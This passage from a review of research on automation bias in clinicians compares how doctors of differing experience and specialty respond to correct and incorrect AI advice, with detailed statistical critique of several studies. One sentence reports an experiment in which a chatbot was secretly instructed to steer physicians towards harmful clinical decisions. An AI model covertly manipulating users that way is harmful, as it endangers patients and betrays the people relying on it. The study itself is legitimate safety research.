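| Accuracy before and after wrong advice | 35% → 17% | 40% → 24% | 42% → 27% | 56% → 36% |
| Aversion ratio | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Wrong answers that stayed wrong despite correct advice | 52% | 50% | 43% | 40% |
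| Accuracy before and after correct advice | 69% → 83% | 64% → 81% | 67% → 83% | 71% → 87% |

The automation-bias ratio falls steadily with experience, but the most experienced physicians still abandoned almost half of their correct answers. Their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, the largest drop of any group. Hedman and colleagues write that these physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", because their ratio was below 1, but a ratio of 0.9 only means that they kept slightly more correct answers than they gave up.

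The students' accuracy fell by 18 points, but it started at only 35% on these three pictures. That is barely better than guessing among three diagnoses, so many of the correct answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses. The most experienced doctors started at 56%, and their correct answers more often reflected real judgement.

The difference between 58% and 47% is also based on few answers. The 34 most experienced doctors gave 102 answers on the three pictures with wrong advice, and about 57 of those were right at first. If they had given up correct answers at the students' rate, they would have made about six more harmful switches. Hedman and colleagues don't report a statistical test of the trend, and three pictures are too few to show that it holds for other eardrums.

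Some of the switching would have happened without wrong advice. According to the published counts, participants changed 9% of their correct answers even when the advice agreed with them. That share would probably have been higher for the pictures with wrong advice, because those pictures were harder.

### A disease that nobody had treated

Experience might also teach a more general habit of checking advice against what happens to patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether doctors do this. They invented both the disease and the drug, so no participant had prior knowledge of either.

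In the first experiment, 105 doctors saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and half "lowly sensitive". The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were meaningless. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

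The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. In a clinic, doctors who acted on such labels would withhold a useful drug from many patients who needed it.

Following the labels also limited what the doctors could learn. On average, they left only three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug.

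The errors of the 118 doctors in the second experiment are harder to excuse on these grounds. This time the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors left about 19 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and around 13 of those would have recovered on their own. The doctors still rated the drug's effectiveness at 47.2 for this group and 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group, when the correct rating for both was zero.

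Vinas and colleagues recorded how long each doctor had practised (13.1 years on average in the first experiment and 10.6 in the second, with a wide spread) but report no analysis by years of practice. They report that the doctors behaved much like members of the public in an earlier version of the experiments, so a medical qualification seems to have given little protection. The results can't show whether a doctor with 30 years' practice would have done better than one with three.

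The task also gave doctors little chance to use their experience. In ordinary practice, a consultant usually doubts a label because the patient doesn't resemble others who had it, but these patients came with no history, symptoms or test results. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI could have been sensible at the start, when the doctors had no other information, but that doesn't explain why the doctors still believed the labels after 60 patients.

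Working in a familiar field may not protect clinicians either. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians work on cases from their own field with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to steer them towards harmful decisions. Clinical experience did not clearly protect the physicians.

### Experience with AI tools

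Experience with decision support, as distinct from experience treating patients, might also help clinicians spot wrong advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had used such tools with clinicians who had not. The 259 participants, from nine US states, chose treatments in written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these or none.

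Participants treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For half of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one of the three conditions. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the software hid the wrong predictions and showed a message that it was deferring to the clinician, an approach called selective prediction.

On the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong prediction and 55% when the software withheld it. The wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used a decision support tool in practice and by 9 points among the 78 who said they had.

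The three-point gap between clinicians who had used AI and those who had not is weak evidence that familiarity with AI helps. Jabbour and colleagues present the comparison as exploratory and did not test it for significance, because the study was too small. The clinicians who had used AI were also older and more likely to be physicians, who train for longer than nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The difference in roles could easily explain part of the three-point gap, though it could explain all of it only if none of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants had used AI before.

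The question was also vague. Participants said whether they had "interacted with a clinical decision support tool", a term that includes drug interaction alerts. Many who answered no had probably used such a tool without thinking of it as decision support.

Familiarity with AI seemed to matter more when the software withheld its prediction. In those cases, clinicians who had used AI before did as well as they had unaided, while the others regained only three of the 12 points they had lost. The others also left patients without a treatment they needed more often than they had without AI. Their rate of such errors was 13 points higher, compared with 2 points higher for the experienced users. The clinicians who were new to AI may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition. If so, using AI had taught the experienced group how to interpret a missing prediction,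 which is a different skill from recognising a wrong one.

None of this shows whether formal training would help, and neither does Qazi and colleagues' trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, because every participant had completed 20 hours of training in AI.

### The cost of resisting advice

If experienced clinicians resist wrong advice only because they resist all advice, they also lose the benefit of correct advice. There is some evidence of this in radiology. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

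In the eye study, doctors who disagreed with the AI and kept their first diagnosis were wrong more than five times as often as they were right. Of all the cases in which doctors kept their first diagnosis, 19.5% were errors that the AI's suggestion could have corrected, and 3.5% were correct diagnoses kept despite a wrong suggestion.

The final scores suggest that the experts would have done better if they had relied more on the AI. They started well ahead of the trainees, but every group finished between 72% and 76%, and the trainees were near the top of that range at 75.5%. With the same advice and a better starting point, the experts should have finished ahead. Perhaps the AI also misread the photographs that the experts misread, so its advice could correct fewer of their errors. But the experts changed so few of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's that under-reliance probably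 explains at least part of the result.

The eye study can therefore support opposite conclusions about experience. The experts changed their minds less often than the trainees, which makes them look better protected, but they also gained less from the AI, which makes them look stubborn. Without separate figures for right and wrong advice at each level of experience, we cannot weigh the errors the experts avoided against the corrections they missed.

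In the otitis study, which reports those figures separately, more experienced participants instead rejected good advice less often, and they also accepted bad advice less often. When the advice was correct, the most experienced doctors left 40% of their wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 52% for the students.

The published counts are not entirely reliable on this point, since they imply 78% accuracy after correct advice, while the paper reports 83%. But the reported accuracy figures support the same conclusion. Correct advice raised the students' accuracy from 69% to 83%, removing 45% of their errors, and raised the most experienced doctors' accuracy from 71% to 87%, removing 55% of theirs.

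Combining the results for right and wrong advice, as Guo and colleagues did, would hide this pattern. By a rough calculation from the ratios, the most experienced doctors changed about 57% of the answers that conflicted with the advice, and the students about 49%. On that measure alone, the doctors would look slightly more easily influenced, although they made better use of the advice whether it was right or wrong. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment were also better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but were no more inclined to reject advice in general.

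The two groups of senior doctors may have had different reasons to trust their own judgement. The eye experts were specialists judging images from their own field. The most experienced doctors in the otitis study worked in general practice, where ear infections are one of hundreds of complaints, and 11 of the 34 were still in specialist training. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that long experience in medicine did not necessarily make these doctors experts on eardrums. Doctors in that position may be more willing to accept a correction.

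Although the experienced doctors made better use of advice, the AI would have to be right about 56% of the time to avoid lowering their accuracy, the same as for the students. This estimate is based on the gains and losses in the table and assumes that wrong advice would do the same damage on easier pictures, which it may not.

In pathology, whether resisting the software made participants less accurate depends on how one counts errors. Judged by the 25% threshold, participants were wrong slightly more often than right when they sided with the software against their first estimate, so they would have done better to resist. But with the software's help, their typical error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. By that measure, the experienced participants who moved least towards the software may have missed some of the benefit. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experience may lead pathologists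 to underuse accurate advice.

Jackson and colleagues found similarly mixed results in their scoping review. Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts. Of the ten studies of how clinicians used the advice, five found that experts followed it less often and five found no clear relationship. Only two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, so the review's conclusion that experts are more resistant to wrong advice rests on little evidence. The review also excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, which would rule out the pathology experiment and many of the small reading studies in radiology.

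Jackson and colleagues conclude that expertise mainly predicts how readily clinicians accept advice. Whether accepting it helps depends on how accurate they are compared with the software. On this view, experts can reasonably trust AI less because they have less to gain from it. But that holds only for experts as a group. Jackson and colleagues add that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

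## Are specialists safer than generalists when the advice is wrong?

Comparing specialties on the same task can help separate task expertise from years in practice, which the Munich aneurysm study could not do. Chest X-rays suit this comparison because emergency physicians and internists often read them but have far less training in reading them than radiologists.

### Chest X-rays with two wrong diagnoses

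For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Everyone judged the same eight chest X-rays online, each with a short patient history and advice that listed findings and gave a diagnosis. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random for each participant. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a deep-learning system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

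Participants could agree with the diagnosis, agree with a slight modification, or disagree and enter their own. When the advice was wrong, the researchers counted any disagreement as a correct answer, even if the participant's diagnosis was wrong.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 138 | 127 |
| Correct when the advice was right | 90% | 75% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 50% | 38% |
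| Gap | 40.1 points | 37.5 points |
| Wrong both times the advice was wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right both times the advice was wrong | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Right on all eight X-rays | 13.0% | 3.9% |
| Right on four or fewer | 2.9% | 27.6% |

The two accuracy rows are derived from the gaps and the figures below them, which Gaube and colleagues published. Both groups did far worse when the advice was wrong, and by almost the same amount. But the internists and emergency physicians were much more likely than the radiologists to get both cases with wrong advice wrong. Gaube and colleagues analysed the groups separately and did not test this difference, but a simple comparison of the two proportions suggests that it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015).

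The wrong advice was probably more persuasive than most software errors. Each wrong diagnosis came with plausible supporting findings, and six other radiologists had checked that the advice was believable. The participants also saw the advice from the start, whereas doctors who consult a colleague have usually looked at the case first.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. The other physicians' ratings and accuracy did not differ significantly by source. A radiologist's stated distrust of AI therefore does not reliably predict whether they will reject its mistakes.

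None of the traits that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would be wrong both times. These were gender, years of practice, knowledge of AI, attitudes towards it, belief in professional autonomy and strength of professional identity. Radiologists with more years in practice were more accurate overall. But most participants were early in their careers (72% were aged 25 to 34), and the radiologists included residents, so the experiment was a weak test of long experience.

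### Equal deference and unequal skill

A simple model shows how the gaps can be similar even though the error rates are very different. Suppose each doctor's own reading of the X-ray is right with probability *a*. If the advice conflicts with that reading, the doctor switches to the advice with probability *d*, whether or not the advice is right.

- When the advice is right, the doctor is correct if their own view was right, or if it was wrong and they switched. Accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*d*.
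- When the advice is wrong, the doctor is correct only if their own view was right and they kept it. Accuracy is *a*(1 − *d*).
- Subtracting the second from the first leaves *d*.

In this model, the gap equals the rate at which doctors defer to conflicting advice, regardless of their skill. Based on the published gaps, that rate is 40% for radiologists and 38% for the other physicians. The accuracy figures then imply that, without advice, radiologists would have been right on about 84% of the X-rays and the other physicians on about 60%. The two groups would have about the same harmful-switch rate, but radiologists would make fewer errors because they started with more correct answers.

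Radiologists accepted right advice more often than the other physicians (90% against 75%) and wrong advice less often (50% against 62%). The model can also explain this without assuming that radiologists have a special talent for spotting bad advice. A doctor who compares the advice with their own reading will tell right advice from wrong fairly well if that reading is usually right.

But other assumptions fit the same figures. If radiologists would have been right on only 70% of the X-rays without advice, they must have abandoned 28% of their correct answers after wrong advice and corrected 68% of their errors after right advice. They would then be harder to mislead than the model implies, and better at recognising which advice to take. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment can't show which account is true.

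Another uncertainty is the model's assumption that doctors who would have been wrong alone would have made the same mistake as the advice. Some probably rejected the advice in favour of a different wrong diagnosis, which was scored as correct. The internists and emergency physicians had more wrong diagnoses of their own, so their 38% is probably the more inflated of the two figures. Each participant saw only two wrong diagnoses, so the shares who were wrong both times describe the groups better than they describe any individual.

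### Adding arrows to the X-rays

Two years later the team repeated the experiment with 223 physicians and the same X-rays, but this time all the advice was right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helped to add arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. Each participant saw arrows on half of the X-rays.

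The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internists and emergency physicians, a statistically significant gain, and by 3.4 points among radiologists, which could be due to chance. Internists and emergency physicians who saw arrows with advice labeled as coming from an AI reached 86.8% accuracy, close to the 88.0% scored by radiologists who saw no arrows and thought the advice came from a colleague.

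The advice was always right, so participants scored a point whenever they agreed with it. The arrows may have helped them see the abnormality, or may just have made the advice more convincing, in which case they would do the same for wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues suspect that these participants would also have accepted wrong advice, because they accepted right advice about as often as participants in the first experiment. But the first experiment shows that a group's acceptance of right advice is a poor guide to its acceptance of wrong advice. Radiologists were more likely than the other participants to accept right advice and less likely to accept wrong advice.

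The follow-up is more informative about years in practice, which mattered less on this task than training in radiology. The internists and emergency physicians had been in practice slightly longer than the radiologists (10.8 years on average, compared with 9.5), but the radiologists' odds of a correct answer were about twice as high. Years in practice made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for specialty.

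Studies give little reason to think that explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias.

### Primary care physicians and skin disease

One recent experiment seems to show that generalists can resist wrong advice completely. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students on photographs of skin, and reported the results in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the paper on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

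The lay people chose between melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and a harmless mole. The physicians and students had to name the disease themselves and could enter up to three diagnoses from an auto-complete list of 445. Most of their images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that clears up on its own), Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. Everyone judged 12 images. The software was wrong on two of them for the lay people and on an average of 2.5 for the physicians and students.

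Participants saw the software's diagnosis in one of four forms:

- the diagnosis and the software's confidence in it, with no further explanation
- the same with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the software
- the same with three similar images that had the same diagnosis
- the same with a short written explanation by a large language model, which received the software's diagnosis and an instruction to justify it

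The researchers also compared human-first with AI-first reading. In the AI-first version, participants reconsidered their answers after the software's diagnosis disappeared from the screen.

Written explanations had the largest effect on lay people. They raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the software was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 points for a diagnosis alone.

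Wrong advice barely changed primary care physicians' accuracy in any of the four forms. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise. Because the lay people had an easier task, Xu and colleagues also compared the physicians with medical students on the same images, and the students deferred to the advice more. Other papers, including *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), have started to cite the result as evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice.

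### How little the physicians had to lose

Without the software, the physicians' first diagnosis was right on only 11.5% of images. Because of this severe floor effect, wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy by more than 11.5 points, even if it had made them abandon every correct answer.

The lay people were right on 69.7% of images unaided, so their accuracy could fall much further than the physicians'. Wrong advice with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1 points, a net loss of about 30% of their correct answers. If the physicians had lost correct answers at the same rate, their accuracy would have fallen by about 3.5 points.

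The experiment was too small to detect a change of that size. Only physicians in the human-first version answered before seeing the advice, and random assignment would have put about half of the 153 in that group. They would have seen wrong advice on about 190 images. If those images were of average difficulty, the physicians would have been right unaided on about 22 of them, or five or six for each form of advice. When Xu and colleagues compared the effect of wrong advice with and without a written explanation, the margin of error was 12 percentage points either way, which is more than the physicians' accuracy could have fallen.

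The physicians in the skin experiment could also have followed wrong advice often without any effect on their scores. A physician who first enters eczema for an image of Lyme disease and then accepts the software's suggestion of pityriasis rosea is wrong both times, so the scores can hide a lack of resistance to wrong advice. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues instead tends to overstate resistance, because a physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis scored a point whatever diagnosis they gave in its place.

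The comparison with students has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right on some images where the software was right but on none where it was wrong. After adjustment for knowledge of skin disease and other factors, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

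But people can also get none of the wrong-advice images right, and so be called deferential, because they don't know the answer. A physician with an unaided accuracy of 11.5% who accepted the software's correct suggestions and always ignored its wrong ones would still have about a three in four chance of being called deferential. A lay person who did the same, but with an unaided accuracy of 70%, would have only a 9% chance. If the students' unaided accuracy was 8% rather than 11.5%, that alone could produce a difference of about seven percentage points between the shares of students and physicians called deferential.

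Xu and colleagues also report that deferential physicians were 19.4 points less accurate than other physicians when working without help. They suggest that the users who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. This may be true, but the definition of "deferential" would produce much of the difference by itself, because physicians who don't know the disease in a wrong-advice image are almost certain to be labeled deferential, while those who know it may not be.

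Some evidence suggests that the physicians were cautious about the software in general. The advice raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis from 11.5% to 33%, but the software was right on about 79% of the images, so they would have been right more than twice as often if they had copied it. When any of their three diagnoses could count, their accuracy rose from 16.1% to about 60%, so many probably added the software's suggestion to their list without putting it first. This would limit the harm from wrong advice, but on these images it made them miss far more correct first diagnoses than it could have saved.

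### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also found that showing the advice first made deference more common. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, although the difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in the group that saw written explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's.

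The increase among physicians is weak evidence. The physicians were split into eight groups of about 19 (four forms of advice, each in two orders), so the 19-point increase amounts to three or four people. The increase also depends on the same definition of deference, and at this level of accuracy most people who meet that definition didn't know the answer. By the end of the second round, accuracy was almost the same for the two orders, both among lay people and among physicians.

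Asking clinicians to answer before they see the advice is still a reasonable precaution, because they can then compare the advice with their own answer. But generalists who are right on one image in nine will usually start with a wrong answer, and the comparison will often lead them to reject good advice.

### The published version and an earlier experiment

Publication does not seem to have changed the main findings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the university department where Xu works, reports the same gain and loss for lay people and steady accuracy for physicians, but not how low the physicians' accuracy was. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. In the preprint, however, written explanations were the least helpful form of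 advice for physicians. They raised accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for a bare diagnosis, though this difference could be due to chance.

The preprint's figures don't show resistance to wrong advice rising steadily with experience, although the Columbia account also says that it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The share of deferential participants was 4 percentage points lower among those with 5 to 10 years of medical experience than among those with 1 to 3 years, 16 points lower among those with 10 to 20, and 3 points lower among those with more than 20. Only the 16-point difference was statistically significant. These comparisons adjust for whether participants were students or physicians, which removes part of the effect of experience, but a direct relationship should still show up more consistently.

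Groh and colleagues had earlier tested dermatologists and primary care physicians in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024). Xu and colleagues compare their results with those of Groh's primary care physicians, who used a system that was right on either 84% or 47% of images. They report that the better system narrowed the gap in the physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin, while the worse one widened it. They infer that physicians may adopt more wrong suggestions as software gets worse, especially on harder images.

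That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the claim that primary care physicians resist wrong advice. It is also indirect, since the gap could have widened because the worse system helped more on light skin than on dark. A direct comparison of specialists and generalists would need to show how often each group abandoned a correct diagnosis after a wrong suggestion.

### Whether specialty changes more than the starting level

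Specialists are more accurate to begin with, which is enough to explain the difference between radiologists and other physicians in the chest X-ray experiment. The skin experiment cannot show whether primary care physicians are easy to mislead, because they had so few correct diagnoses to give up. It also included no dermatologists for comparison.

The Munich aneurysm study weakly suggests that specialty also affects susceptibility itself. The general radiologists and neuroradiologists started at almost the same level, but the false marks made only the general radiologists less certain. However, the difference was four readings out of 30, and the neuroradiologists' greater experience could also explain it.

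Specialists are therefore clearly more accurate before they see advice, but how specialty affects susceptibility to wrong advice remains uncertain. Their higher starting accuracy still helps patients, because it leaves fewer wrong final diagnoses even if specialists and generalists defer equally often. This protection is far from complete, since 72% of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment accepted at least one of the two wrong diagnoses.

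## Is it experience that protects, or being accurate without help?

Higher unaided accuracy may explain much of the protection that studies attribute to experience, as it can for specialty. Senior clinicians are usually right more often than juniors when they work alone, so they will tend to be right more often after wrong advice too, even if they are just as likely to abandon a correct answer.

Suppose one doctor is right on 40% of cases and ignores all advice. Another is right on 80% without advice but gives up half of those correct answers when the advice is wrong. If wrong advice never corrects an error, both doctors will be right on 40% of the cases with wrong advice. They would look the same in a study that records only final answers, even though wrong advice often misleads the second doctor and never the first.

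### Labels based on two cases

Some researchers label participants as easily misled if they get every case with wrong advice wrong. With only two such cases, this can mislabel doctors who ignore the advice. A doctor who ignores all advice and is right 40% of the time has a 36% chance of getting both wrong (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 4% for one who is right 80% of the time. The primary care physicians whom Xu and colleagues sorted into "deferential" and "non-deferential" had an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, which would make the chance about 78%.

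Gaube and colleagues called physicians "susceptible" if they answered incorrectly on both X-rays that came with wrong advice. Lack of knowledge affects this label less, because any disagreement with the wrong advice counted as correct.

A bigger problem with the "susceptible" label is that physicians could get it through bad luck. The radiologists were right on 50% of the X-rays with wrong advice. If each had had the same 50% chance on every X-ray, 25% would have been wrong both times, and 27.5% actually were. For the internists and emergency physicians, the same calculation gives 39%, and the actual figure was 41.7%. Most of the "susceptible" physicians could therefore have been no easier to mislead than their colleagues.

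This may be why years of practice and the other traits that Gaube and colleagues measured didn't predict who was susceptible. No trait can reliably predict a label that depends mostly on chance, so their result is weak evidence that experience makes no difference.

Using more cases would help, but not always enough. With ten wrong-advice cases, a doctor who is right 40% of the time and ignores all advice would have less than a 1% chance of getting all ten wrong. At 11.5% accuracy, the chance would still be 29%. On tasks that hard, researchers need to know what each clinician would have answered alone.

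### Who gained from AI in a study of 140 radiologists

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested whether experience and unaided accuracy predict which radiologists benefit from AI. They analysed 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford. Of the radiologists, 107 worked for companies that read scans remotely, and each read 60 X-rays, half with AI and half without. The other 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group and read the same 60 X-rays both with and without AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart.

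The AI was CheXpert, a research model that performs about as well as board-certified radiologists. The AI and the radiologists each gave a probability from 0 to 100 for 15 findings, including pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and a fractured rib. Yu and colleagues measured a radiologist's error as the difference from the average probability given by five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience. If the specialists averaged 95 and a radiologist said 70, the error was 25 points. The benefit of AI was the amount by which it reduced a radiologist's average error.

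With AI, average error fell by up to 1.4 points for some radiologists and rose by up to 1.3 for others. Their average unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so changes of this size could noticeably change a radiologist's rank among their peers.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict who would gain, using a survey completed by 136 of the radiologists. It recorded whether they had more than six years' experience (the median), whether they specialised in chest radiology and whether they had used AI tools before. The researchers fitted a model to half of the radiologists and used it to predict the gains of the other half, then swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points on average, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. Perfect sorting would have produced a gap of 0.83 points between the two groups.

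None of the three characteristics predicted the overall benefit on its own either. The results were similar when the researchers measured how well radiologists ranked X-rays with a finding above those without it. The margin of error for each group was about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect of experience, but that effect would have to be much smaller than the differences among individual radiologists.

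### How luck can look like a benefit for weak readers

Yu and colleagues showed that an apparent link between radiologists' unaided accuracy and their gain from AI was false. The link seemed plausible because weaker radiologists have more room to improve. It also looked strong when tested in the obvious way, with each extra point of unaided error associated with an extra 0.357 points of gain (p < 0.001).

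Any score is partly luck, so regression to the mean can make AI seem to help weak radiologists and harm strong ones even when it has no effect. Suppose two radiologists each have a true average error of 10 points. On the cases they read alone, one is unlucky and averages 12, while the other is lucky and averages 8. With the AI, both average their usual 10, so the first seems to have improved by 2 points and the second to have worsened by 2.

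In symbols, let *u\** be a radiologist's true unaided error, *a\** their true error with AI and *e* the luck in the unaided score. The measured unaided error is *u\** + *e*. The measured gain is this figure minus the error with AI, so *e* is part of both numbers. A regression of gain on unaided error then gives this slope:

slope = [Cov(*u\** − *a\**, *u\**) + Var(*e*)] ÷ [Var(*u\**) + Var(*e*)]

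Cov (covariance) measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and Var (variance) measures how much one quantity varies. The covariance term measures the real relationship between unaided error and gain. If there is no real relationship, the slope equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from luck. For example, if luck accounts for a third of the variation, each extra point of unaided error will appear to bring a third of a point of gain.

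Split sampling avoids this by using different cases for the two measurements. For the radiologists who read the same X-rays with and without AI, the method works as follows:

1. Take one case and subtract the radiologist's error with AI from their error without it. This is the gain on that case.
2. Average the radiologist's unaided error over all their other cases.
3. Repeat this for every case and every radiologist, and test whether the average from step 2 predicts the gain from step 1.

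A lucky or unlucky reading of one case no longer affects both numbers. For the radiologists who read each X-ray only once, the researchers subtracted the average error on separate cases read with AI from the error on one case read without it.

The average from step 2 still includes some luck, which makes any real link look weaker than it is. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the slope by the estimated share of the variation not due to luck. After this correction, unaided error still did not significantly predict the overall gain. The table shows the average gain in points for five bands of unaided error.

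| Unaided error | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, using the same cases | −1.15 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Gain, using separate cases | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.42 |

AI seemed to make the most accurate radiologists worse by more than a point when the same cases were used to measure both their unaided accuracy and the effect of AI. When separate cases were used, the loss shrank to a quarter of a point, which could be due to chance, and radiologists with higher unaided error no longer gained more from AI.

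The same problem can affect any study that groups clinicians by their scores on the test itself. Readers with unusually high unaided scores will lose some correct answers at the second reading whatever advice they get, so wrong advice will seem to mislead them more than it did. Comparisons by training grade, such as Ho and colleagues' pneumothorax study, mostly avoid this because a person's grade doesn't depend on their luck in the test.

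Radiologists who made smaller errors without AI also tended to make smaller errors with it. Those in the lowest band of unaided error had an average error of 8.0 points with AI, compared with 14.9 points for those in the highest band. The most accurate readers did not gain more or less from the AI's predictions than the others.

A newer analysis, Martin's (2026) *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, suggests that less accurate radiologists may gain slightly more after all, though the link fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Martin used data from all 227 radiologists in the experiment, kept the cases separate, and scored each answer as right or wrong instead of measuring its distance from the specialists' average.

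The link became clearer when Martin also accounted for confidence calibration. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 percentage points more (p = 0.005). *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2026) had found the same pattern in people judging whether someone in a photograph was over 21. But in a subsample meant to match Yu's 140 radiologists, Martin found no significant link. Both analyses are consistent with a small effect that 140 radiologists were too few to detect.

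### A test of overall benefit is a weak test of who is misled

Neither analysis shows who is most easily misled, because both measure the overall effect of AI, and the AI's predictions were usually close to the specialists' view. Yu and colleagues did find that wrong predictions increased radiologists' error. When the AI was within 20 points of the specialists' average, error fell by 0.7 points, but when it was more than 80 points off, error rose by 16.8 points.

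But the AI's prediction was that badly wrong in only 371 of the assessments, compared with 176,130 in which it was within 20 points. Even if these bad predictions had added 34 points to the error of less experienced radiologists and nothing to that of their seniors, the two groups' average gains would have differed by less than 0.1 points, which the study could not have detected. Experience could therefore protect radiologists against the AI's worst mistakes without a detectable effect on Yu's results.

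The effect of the AI's mistakes also depended on their direction. Radiologists' error rose by 2.9 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but fell by 2.7 points when it was 20 to 40 points too low. This is roughly the reverse of the Nottingham mammography study, in which readers did worse when the software missed a cancer and better when it raised a false alarm. One possible reason is that the radiologists' own probabilities were often too high, so a prediction that was too low made them more accurate. Yu and colleagues caution that they did not choose when the AI would be wrong. The X-rays on which it was too high may have differed in other ways from those on which it was too low.

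### Underusing the AI while being misled by it

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) analysed how radiologists in the same experiment weighed the AI's predictions against their judgement. The main analysis covers two broad findings: white patches in the lungs, and an abnormal outline of the heart and the area around it. The AI was more accurate on these than 78% of the radiologists. A perfect combination of its predictions and a typical radiologist's judgement would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

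Access to the AI did not improve the radiologists' average performance, even though seeing its predictions moved their probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Confident predictions that a finding was absent improved performance, uncertain predictions worsened it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first is that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. The researchers describe how a radiologist reaches a final judgement with this equation:

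log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (log of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (the radiologist's own log-odds)

The odds of a finding are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, so a probability of 30% means odds of about 0.43. The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner with independent evidence would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and their own view (*d* = 1). In the best-fitting estimates, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight (*b* = 0.26) and their own view nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88).

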